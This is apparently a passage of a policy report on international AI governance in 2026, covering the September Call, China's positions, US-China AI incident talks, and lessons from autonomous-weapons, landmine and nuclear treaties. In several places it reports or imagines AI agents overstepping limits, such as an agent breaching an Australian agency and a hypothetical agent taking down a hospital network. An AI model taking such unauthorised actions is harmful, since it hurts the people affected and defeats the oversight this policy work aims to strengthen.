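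Earlier in September, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that it had not received an important model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others, including partners abroad, as soon as possible. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as part of a pattern, the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, although the other accounts name only Mythos 5.1. De Zoete stressed that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The evidence therefore shows only a partial gap in access, and his letter does not establish that the White House caused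 it.

The episode is directly relevant to the September signatories' demand for independent evaluation. The British institute is one of the best-funded government testers in the world, but its access depends on voluntary arrangements with American firms, and a request from Washington was enough to put those arrangements in doubt. An institute in Kenya or Singapore, with less money and shorter relationships with the firms, would be in a weaker position. Governments abroad may also need tests that American officials have no particular reason to run, such as how a model behaves in their own languages or whether it can attack their networks. Australia, which signed the Call, learned from June's breach that an American company's agent could harm a foreign public agency.

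The administration says it prefers to leave companies alone, but earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, Business Standard reported. The administration therefore accepts strong government control over frontier models when it exercises that control itself. If it objects to the September Call's third demand, the objection is more likely to be about who would hold the authority than about whether anyone should.

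Evaluations by a single government also need protection from that government's politics. By November the American testing centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press report on concerns about the centre's independence. A White House that wants American companies to win has an interest in favourable results. An institute in a country without that interest could at least repeat the tests.

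OpenAI wants the American centre to lead work on international standards with other national institutes, including Britain's, Enikos reported. This might suit Washington better than a UN body because it would leave the United States in charge and avoid a new global authority. But the other institutes could contribute little unless they were allowed to test the models.

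## Why does China stay out, and where do Britain, Japan and India stand?

China's foreign ministry has made no known comment on the September Call, and Libnanews' account of the Paris Call contains no Chinese reaction. The best evidence of China's reasons is therefore its record on earlier texts and its officials' statements about AI in the same weeks. Much of what they said agrees with the September signatories. Six days before the launch, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

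### Which texts China has joined

China has joined three of the eight main texts that summits and coalitions of governments have issued on AI since November 2023.

| Text | China | Other parties at launch | Role for outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Joined | 27 countries and the EU | None specified |
| Bletchley statement on testing, November 2023 | Not a party | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | Governments and developers work together on tests |
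| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Not a party | 10 countries and the EU | Cooperation among AI safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Attended, did not sign | 27 countries and the EU | "Credible external evaluations" |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Joined | 57 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Joined | 85 countries and 2 organisations | None |
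| September Call, 2026 | Did not sign | 20 countries and the Commission president | "Qualified evaluators" with "sufficient access" |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | 9 countries and 9 companies | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" |

The five texts that China did not join all give someone other than the developer a role in testing models, while the three it joined do not. China may object to outside evaluators, but the five texts also came mostly from the United States and its allies, so we cannot tell from the record alone whether it objects to the evaluators or to the other signatories. Not every absence was a refusal, since small groups that did not include China wrote the testing statement and the Seoul Declaration. The Seoul ministers' statement is a clearer case because Chinese officials took part in the discussion and then did not sign.

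China has agreed to more at the UN. In March 2024 it joined the consensus on the General Assembly's first AI resolution, which the United States sponsored, and four months later it sponsored its own, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The Assembly also adopted without a vote the Global Digital Compact, which includes a commitment to "robust human oversight" of AI. China can evidently accept language on human control when all UN members have negotiated it.

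### What China proposes instead

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. One of its principles is that organisations developing AI should ensure that it always remains under human control. The September signatories wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This is broader than control alone, since people may be able to switch a system off without directing it or watching what it does. But only the Chinese version states who has to act. China also asked for testing based on levels of risk, and for AI systems that people can review, monitor and trace.

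The rest of the Initiative has less in common with the September Call. China stresses national sovereignty and every country's equal right to develop AI, whatever its political system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress. It also opposes using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains, an obvious reference to American restrictions on chip exports.

The Initiative also supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. So China had asked for something close to the September Call's third demand almost three years earlier, but specified the UN. Stubb and Støre left the UN's role open, which did not bring in the United States and may have made the text less attractive to China.

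In July 2025 China published a longer Global AI Governance Action Plan at its annual AI conference in Shanghai. Most of its 13 points concern development, such as computing infrastructure, data, energy use and help for poorer countries. On safety, it proposes assessing risks and sharing information about threats, and it backs the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. Its principles include "safe and controllable", a phrase Chinese officials have long used for technology the state can rely on and supervise. The phrase is therefore broader than human control of an AI system and could be satisfied in other ways.

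At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. Chinese officials described it as a way to coordinate rules and technical standards and spread access to AI, particularly in developing countries. The September signatories wanted an institution that could enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, but neither task was prominent in the Chinese proposal. A government that mainly wants affordable AI might prefer China's plan, but the plan would do little for one that fears an uncontrollable model.

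China has also kept writing guidance for its own developers. On 14 September 2026 it released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which updated its classification of risks and recommended technical safeguards, according to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026).

### Possible explanations for China's absence

China's own statements directly support only one explanation for why it stays out, which is that it prefers the UN. Guo called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and said a global framework should rest on "broad-based consensus". A text that twenty governments publish and then invite others to sign does not fit that description, but China joined the Bletchley Declaration, which did not fit it either. The related idea that China prefers forums it leads is an inference from its plans for Shanghai.

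China had contact with the two initiators. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, visited Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Norway in early July 2026. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *China, Nordic countries agree to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance* (2026), reports that all four countries agreed to strengthen dialogue with China on AI governance and to safeguard the UN's role. It is not publicly known whether Stubb or Støre used this contact before launching the Call.

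The second explanation is that China distrusts coalitions of American allies. China has publicly opposed exclusive groups, but it is an inference that this explains its absence from the September Call. Eleven of the 20 countries that signed at the launch belong to NATO, the American-led military alliance. But the signatories also include South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, which belong with China to the BRICS group of emerging economies, and Kazakhstan, a friendly neighbour of China. The United States did not sign.

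The signatories' reference to warnings by AI executives may also have put China off. When Amodei called for slower development a week before the launch, he also argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), Guo responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance. Guo asked for stronger safeguards the next day, so he was probably objecting to the rivalry in Amodei's argument more than to the idea that AI is dangerous.

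The claim that China resists outside evaluation is only an inference, drawn mainly from the pattern in the table. China would have a plausible motive, because an evaluator with deep access to a Chinese developer could learn which chips the developer uses and how well it manages with them. That would interest an American government trying to restrict those chips. But the September signatories did not say that evaluators must be foreign, so China could have named a domestic institute and claimed to comply.

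The last explanation is that China puts direct talks with Washington first. Senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September, the day before the launch, and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. Xi arrived in the United States three days later. Signing a text that the United States had declined might have complicated a visit at which he also wanted progress on trade. This too is inference, and it would explain China's absence only for those few days, since the Call stayed open for endorsement after Xi went home.

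China's preference for the UN is the best-documented explanation, but it does not explain by itself why China signed in Paris and New Delhi but not in September 2026. Moving the same demands to the UN might bring China in if it objects to the coalition, but not if it stayed out because it resists evaluators.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held one round of official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. The current series began during trade negotiations in September 2026, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led what the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, called the first dialogue. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026), Bessent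 said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks such as AI agents behaving uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit, the White House announced two separate arrangements. One is a channel for communicating about AI incidents, meant to keep serious ones from escalating. The other is a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, pointed out that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (limits meant to keep AI safe) while his officials discussed them.

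The White House calls the second arrangement the U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). However, the official Chinese account of the leaders' November meeting kept "artificial intelligence", and Abiri (2026) wrote about the "China–US AI dialogue" in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in Caixin, a Chinese business publication. The difference would matter if the American term meant only systems far more capable than people, because the agreement might then not cover an ordinary agent that broke into a hospital network. But the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the dispute is probably about presentation.

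Neither the US nor China has said publicly which incidents would justify using their AI incident channel or what each would have to tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

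Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger for using the planned US-China incident channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

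Suppose an American company's agent did that to a Chinese hospital during a test. Chinese investigators would trace the attack to American servers and might think the US government had ordered it. A prompt message from Washington could prevent a dangerous response, but only if the company had noticed the breach and told the US government, and if China believed the message. The channel would also not help a hospital in Norway or Kenya, because only the US and China are parties to it.

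In early October Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. Bessent was more open to it on 10 November, in a speech previewing the leaders' next meeting. He expected the two sides to share "best practices" for testing new models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September Call also includes testing before release and human control, but Bessent spoke of comparing methods, which does not require any company to run a test.

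Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Xi said their countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). His 2023 Initiative used almost exactly the same wording. Trump told NBC it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same trip he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

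Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). This is a change of tone from September, when he dismissed any attempt at international control. He may always have objected less to limits themselves than to limits that other countries help to set. But nothing is in writing, so it is hard to tell whether his policy has changed or he was only being friendly after the meeting.

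Bessent reported a specific understanding that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA noted that no written statement after the talks included it.

The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen was separate from the formal round of talks that the White House had promised. United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed that round for 27 November and that officials were settling the agenda and participants. On 24 November, Caixin still described it as upcoming. It is unclear whether the officials met as planned.

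Even if the meeting had taken place on time, it might have settled little. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September summit's modest results might already be near the most the relationship allows, VOA reported. In McGuire's view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up, so both are reluctant to accept limits. Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the talks, also handle tariffs and trade disputes, so either government could slow the AI talks to gain something elsewhere. One advantage is that both men report to leaders who can act on what they agree.

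### Britain, Japan and India

Britain, Japan and India were also missing from the September Call at its launch, though none of them has China's reasons for distrust.

Britain has the longest record on the subject, having convened the first summit at Bletchley. Press accounts of the September launch give no British reason for staying out. Britain complained that the Paris statement of February 2025 contained little on global governance, but that complaint cannot apply to a text that proposes an international institution. Britain may have stayed out because its testers depend on voluntary access to American models, which a public disagreement with Washington could put at risk. But according to the Dutch government's list, Britain then signed the Paris Call without the United States, which weakens this explanation.

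Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the November meeting in Paris remotely. According to Libnanews, he offered the expertise of Britain's institute and linked cooperation on risk to AI's benefits, including possible treatments for cancer and dementia.

Japan is also on the Dutch list for the Paris Call. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wanted more exchange on risk assessment, drawing on the expertise of Japan's AI safety institute, but said that states could take different approaches to supervising models. This fits Japan's 2025 AI act, which promotes the technology and relies on companies' cooperation, with no penalties for developers. A government with such a law could more easily sign the Paris Call, in which developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate", than a demand for "mandatory" testing. Takaichi has not cited the law as her reason for missing the September Call, so the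 link is an inference.

Her approach makes it easier for countries with very different laws to work together. Its weakness is that a frontier model is usually available worldwide within hours. If a developer can release it first in the country with the lightest supervision, stricter governments' checks may come too late.

India signed neither text at its launch. Its position is clearest in the New Delhi Declaration, which concentrates on access to AI and leaves out loss of control. India has no settled objection to safety language, since it joined the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. But it wants to close the gap between countries, and the September signatories promised only to avoid "widening the gap". India also shares some of China's preference for the UN, and both endorsed a BRICS statement in July 2025 that put the UN at the centre of AI governance. Finally,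 India regards itself as a future great power and may see little advantage in signing a text that Finland and Norway have already written.

Burnham intends to put AI at the forefront of the G20 when Britain holds its presidency in 2027, and he wants to use the year to advance international standards, Libnanews reported. This could bring Britain together with the United States, China, Japan and India, which are all members. Støre has said he would welcome the subject there. Only five of the countries that signed the September Call at its launch are G20 members in their own right: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. Finland is represented through the EU, and Norway is not a member.

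The G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could remove any phrase it disliked. Still, in 2019, under a Japanese presidency and during Trump's first term, its members backed voluntary AI principles that included safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination". Britain could start from those principles, which both great powers have already accepted, but it would have to persuade them to add what the principles lack, such as a common test or a duty to report incidents.

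## What happened when middle powers led on weapons without the great powers?

Middle powers have been writing rules on weapons for much longer than on frontier AI, and the results are easier to measure. Observers can count the landmines a government has destroyed, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a frontier model is under human control.

The closest parallel to the September Call is the campaign for human control of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person directing them. The campaign covers only the use of force, so "control" has a narrower meaning there than in the Call.

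### Four years of votes on autonomous weapons

Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly every year since 2023. Governments vote on it first in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, and again in the full Assembly some weeks later. Some delegations miss one of the two votes, so a fair comparison between years has to use the same body. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

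| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 for | Neither against nor abstaining | Abstained | Against |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Totals only | Totals only | Totals only |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| 2026 | 163 for, 5 against | Usually votes in December | Against | Not among those against | Against |

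The country positions for 2023 are from the committee vote, in which Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger voted against, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). The full Assembly's total for that year comes from a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* gives the 2024 totals but no breakdown by country.

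In 2025 the United States voted against the resolution in the full Assembly alongside Russia, Belarus, Burundi, Israel and North Korea, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records. It also opposed the next resolution, in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

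Support in the committee stayed between 156 and 164 states throughout, so the annual votes did little to widen the coalition, but its supporters asked for more over time. In 2024 they arranged informal talks in New York, which 96 states attended the following May. In 2025 they asked the states negotiating in Geneva to finish the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called this "a modest approach" in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In 2026 they called for the negotiations themselves, and slightly more states voted for that than for the milder 2025 text.

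The American change of position came with the modest text of 2025, so the change of administration explains it better than firmer wording does.

Regional groups had prepared some of this support. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for urgent negotiation of a binding agreement in February 2023, and that 15 Caribbean states adopted their own declaration that September. No country from either region is on the September Call's launch list. Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed the September Call, but both abstained on autonomous weapons in 2023, and Türkiye abstained again in 2025. Some governments are evidently more willing to endorse human control of AI as a principle than to support a process that might limit their weapons.

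### The Geneva talks

The talks on an actual agreement take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. Its parties decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a decision alone, and Austria's majority in New York has no formal weight.

The convention's parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the existing draft. A year later, the parties' expert group agreed by consensus on a text defining the weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's review conference, which opened on 16 November 2026, then had to decide whether to start treaty negotiations.

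Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a binding international instrument on AI weapons but did not secure one. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments and that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. After negotiating through the last night, the parties agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. Experts will also recommend whether it should be binding.

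Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had asked for negotiations the month before. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that technology is moving faster than diplomacy. Nakamitsu has a point, since the parties had never before agreed to draw up an instrument, but the new mandate keeps the consensus rule, so any party can still block binding rules in 2028.

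Austria and its partners could also seek a treaty conference through the General Assembly, which can convene one by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban. They have probably held back because the states furthest ahead with autonomous weapons would stay away.

### Three summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Its texts are political declarations, like the September Call, and they cover military AI in general. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares support for the three texts.

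| Summit | Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit; 45 on Spain's later list | No | No |

Of the 85 states that attended the A Coruña summit, 35 signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. By late February, 40 had signed, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 countries, still only just over half the number that attended. Thirteen of the 20 countries that signed the September Call at its launch are on the Spanish list, so largely the same governments support both efforts.

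The great powers left one at a time, but other states also hesitated, for reasons other than the great powers' absence. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to several delegates, tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to be the only ones that accept them.

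RSIS rejected the idea that a rival UN process had drawn support away, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsor the UN resolutions on military AI. The General Assembly adopted their 2025 resolution by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia against. The resolution did little more than arrange an informal exchange of views in Geneva, a much smaller commitment for a government than accepting the 20 principles proposed at A Coruña.

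The states at A Coruña agreed that national policies should guarantee human responsibility throughout a military AI system's life. They also supported helping the people who build and use such systems to exercise informed judgement. Responsibility is weaker than control, because a court or a ministry can hold a commander responsible for a weapon that nobody was able to stop. An expert commission set up through the summits had recommended a binding agreement to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control, but RSIS notes that the states left this out.

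In 2025, 118 states voted in the General Assembly to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Britain, France, the United States and Russia voted against the resolution, and every other nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. These governments may still want humans to decide on any nuclear strike, since a government can share that aim and refuse to let others set terms for its arsenal. But Britain and France, which both later signed the Paris Call, were as unwilling as the great powers to accept an outside demand about their own technology.

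### The landmine ban

Canada led the coalition behind the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention. Its supporters negotiated outside the weapons convention in Geneva, which decides by consensus, so they could agree on a complete ban on anti-personnel mines without the consent of the United States, China or Russia. None of the three has joined. The treaty entered into force in 1999, and 162 countries now belong to it.

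The Mine Ban Treaty's clearest effect has been on its members' stockpiles. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the latest annual Landmine Monitor, 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Of the 162 parties, 157 report that they hold none. Greece and Ukraine still have stockpiles, in breach of the treaty. Thirty-two parties have cleared all known minefields on their territory.

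The effect on production is harder to establish. Fifteen states outside the treaty make anti-personnel mines or keep the option of making them, and five (India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea) appear to be actively producing or developing them. Without a comparison with the years before 1997, this short list doesn't show how much the treaty changed.

In the latest reporting period, most confirmed mine use by governments was by Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia, which are outside the treaty. The exception is Ukraine, which announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty during its war with Russia and has since made and used mines, some dropped by drone. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful. Monitors had received reports of new mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia but had not confirmed them, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit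 five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

Landmines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. The annual figure had fallen to about 4,700 in 2022 before rising again, according to the news site The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026). The rise is weak evidence against the Mine Ban Treaty, because half the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined, and the count includes munitions the treaty doesn't cover and mines laid years ago. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributed the increase in Syria to civilians returning home after the Assad government fell.

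Supporters also hoped the ban would restrain states that refused to sign, by making the weapon disreputable, and there is some sign that it did. The United States adopted its own limits on landmines without joining, and in 2025 only Russia voted against the General Assembly's annual resolution in support of the treaty. But the American limits were voluntary, so a new government could reverse them, and the Trump administration did so that same year, as Common Dreams reported in *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

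### Finland and the first withdrawals

No country had left the landmine treaty until five of Russia's neighbours began to withdraw in 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

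The five governments gave Russia's threat to the region as their reason. Russia had never joined the ban, which, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted*, gave it a military edge over neighbours that kept to it. Finland's armed forces planned to start training conscripts with mines in 2026. Finland intends to begin producing one million mines in 2028, and Poland wants almost 15 million.

Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, doubts the mines will help much. She thinks governments want to show voters they are doing something, and that the war in Ukraine is now fought mostly with drones, which mines cannot stop. If she is right, the withdrawals are even more worrying for other agreements, because they would mean a threatened state may give up a commitment even to regain a weapon of doubtful value.

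Finland launched the September Call eight months after its withdrawal took effect, and Estonia and Latvia signed it. This is legally consistent, because the treaty allows members to leave, Finland followed the procedure, and the September Call covers a different subject. But the withdrawal is direct evidence of how one of the Call's two initiators treats a restraint that a hostile neighbour does not share. It also shows what a treaty adds to a declaration. Finland had to announce its departure and wait half a year, during which other governments could object, whereas a signatory can stop supporting the September Call without telling anyone.

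### The nuclear weapons ban

Non-nuclear states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021. It bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, among other things. It has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it.

All nine states that have or probably have nuclear weapons are outside the nuclear weapons ban treaty. They also boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The ban has therefore removed no warheads. The president of the General Assembly told the conference that more than 12,000 remain and that the total is likely to grow, as quoted in UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). The last treaty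 limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026. The ban offered no substitute for that treaty, though it did not cause it to expire.

Its supporters point to smaller effects. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened compensation for people its tests had harmed. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, took these as signs of the conference's influence. The timing fits, but veterans and test victims in both countries had their own reasons to press for these steps, so the evidence is weak. The parties agreed on a UN-run programme to match communities harmed by testing with offers of help, but postponed a trust fund to pay for it.

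The conference also called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems. This demand takes the same form as those in the September Call, with governments that lack a technology telling those that have it how to behave.

### Which lessons apply to frontier AI

Landmines were a favourable case for a coalition of middle powers because they were cheap, many countries held them, and most armies could manage without them. A government that joined could destroy its own mines without anyone's permission, and the 55 million destroyed mines came from members' own arsenals. Most of the September signatories have no equivalent to give up, because a few companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, so a ban on dangerous models by Kenya and Iceland would not reduce the number that exist.

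In that respect the nuclear ban is the better comparison, and a discouraging one, though it is not exact either. No nuclear-armed state depends on selling warheads to the ban's members, whereas AI companies want customers in the countries that signed the September Call. OpenAI and Anthropic have also accepted some commitments in the Paris Call, which gives governments a way to influence the technology even when its home government does not take part.

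The landmine campaign also sought to ban a weapon that was easy to define and recognize. An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person touches or approaches it, and an investigator can often identify one from a photograph. Governments needed more than a decade of talks in Geneva to agree on a definition even for autonomous weapons, which suggests that defining the September Call's capability thresholds could take years if every state has to consent. A smaller group could do it faster, but fewer states would accept the result.

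Public shame will probably work less well for AI. Campaigners against mines could show voters the people mines had injured, many of them children, whereas the AI incidents of summer 2026 mostly involved computer networks. The harm the September signatories fear most may also come without a long series of smaller tragedies to prepare public opinion.

The Landmine Monitor is easier to copy. A coalition of campaign groups has published it 28 times without any power to inspect, and it names governments that break the treaty. An equivalent for AI could record whether signatories had set up the incident reporting and whistleblower channels they promised. It could include much less about the models themselves, because companies hold that evidence, whereas researchers can find mines in the ground.

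Finland's withdrawal is likely to matter more for AI than it did for mines. Finland chose a weapon of limited value over a promise its neighbour never made. A state facing a similar threat will be even harder to persuade to give up an AI system that it believes could decide a war. Restraint among middle powers is therefore most likely to last where it does little to weaken their security, as with tests and incident reports, or where their main rivals accept it too.

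The landmine ban needed well over a hundred governments to act, and a single producer outside it could still supply a war. The concentration of frontier AI has one advantage, since an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most of what the September signatories are worried about. None of the coalitions described here has brought either government into a binding agreement, although China has so far abstained in most of the recorded votes on autonomous weapons where Russia and, lately, the United States have voted no.

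## Were the promises kept, and did they shape later agreements?

The influence of a declaration on AI has to be inferred from later texts, new institutions and the conduct of governments and companies, whereas the mines that armies destroy can be counted. The table lists five signs of influence from weakest to strongest and gives another possible explanation for each.

| Sign of influence | What else could explain it |
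|---|---|
| A similar agreement follows soon afterwards | Both respond to the same events |
| A later text uses the same wording | Both draw on an older text, or the phrase is common |
| A later text cites the declaration by name | The drafters are being polite to governments in the room |
| Governments set up a body that the declaration proposed | They had already planned it |
| A government or company changes what it does | It was responding to law, customers or rivals |

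Deadlines help to separate these explanations, because a company that acts just before a promised date was probably acting on the promise.

### What came out of Bletchley and Seoul

The clearest product of the Bletchley summit is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it can go wrong. Governments at the summit agreed to support it, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before the next summit.

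Bengio told the Security Council in September 2025 that 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN had given the project a mandate and that more than 100 independent experts worked on it, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The UK government's *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* (2025) noted that Britain hosts the secretariat. Scientists would have reviewed this evidence without a summit, but probably not with a mandate from 30 governments.

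The report may also have been a model for the UN's scientific panel. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, but this is weak evidence of influence because the UN's climate panel is an older and more obvious model.

Britain and the United States decided to create national testing institutes before the Bletchley summit, so its declaration cannot have caused either decision, although the institutes are often credited to Bletchley. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced Britain's institute on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit, and the American one grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October. The approaching summit did give both governments a reason to have something to announce. Canada and South Korea opened institutes in November 2024, six months after the leaders in Seoul had backed the idea, but Canada had budgeted for its own a month before the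 Seoul meeting.

The Seoul summit can more plausibly be credited with the network that connects the institutes. Leaders there set out in an annex how such bodies might cooperate, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members have since tested models jointly. Four of the ten signed the September Call as countries, and the president of the European Commission also signed. Several signatories therefore already belonged to a group working on the common standards and trusted evaluation they were asking for. In November 2026 the Paris signatories gave the network, by then renamed, a role in making test results comparable.

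The Seoul summit's effect on companies is easiest to see in their published safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so those frameworks did not result from it. The other companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all did so in the final days, though xAI published only a draft, and this timing is hard to explain without the commitments.

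California's Senate Bill 53 later required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks its signatories to write one. Legislators could have copied the companies' documents without thinking of the Seoul promise. Even so, no other summit promise on frontier AI has come as close to becoming law.

### How well companies kept their word

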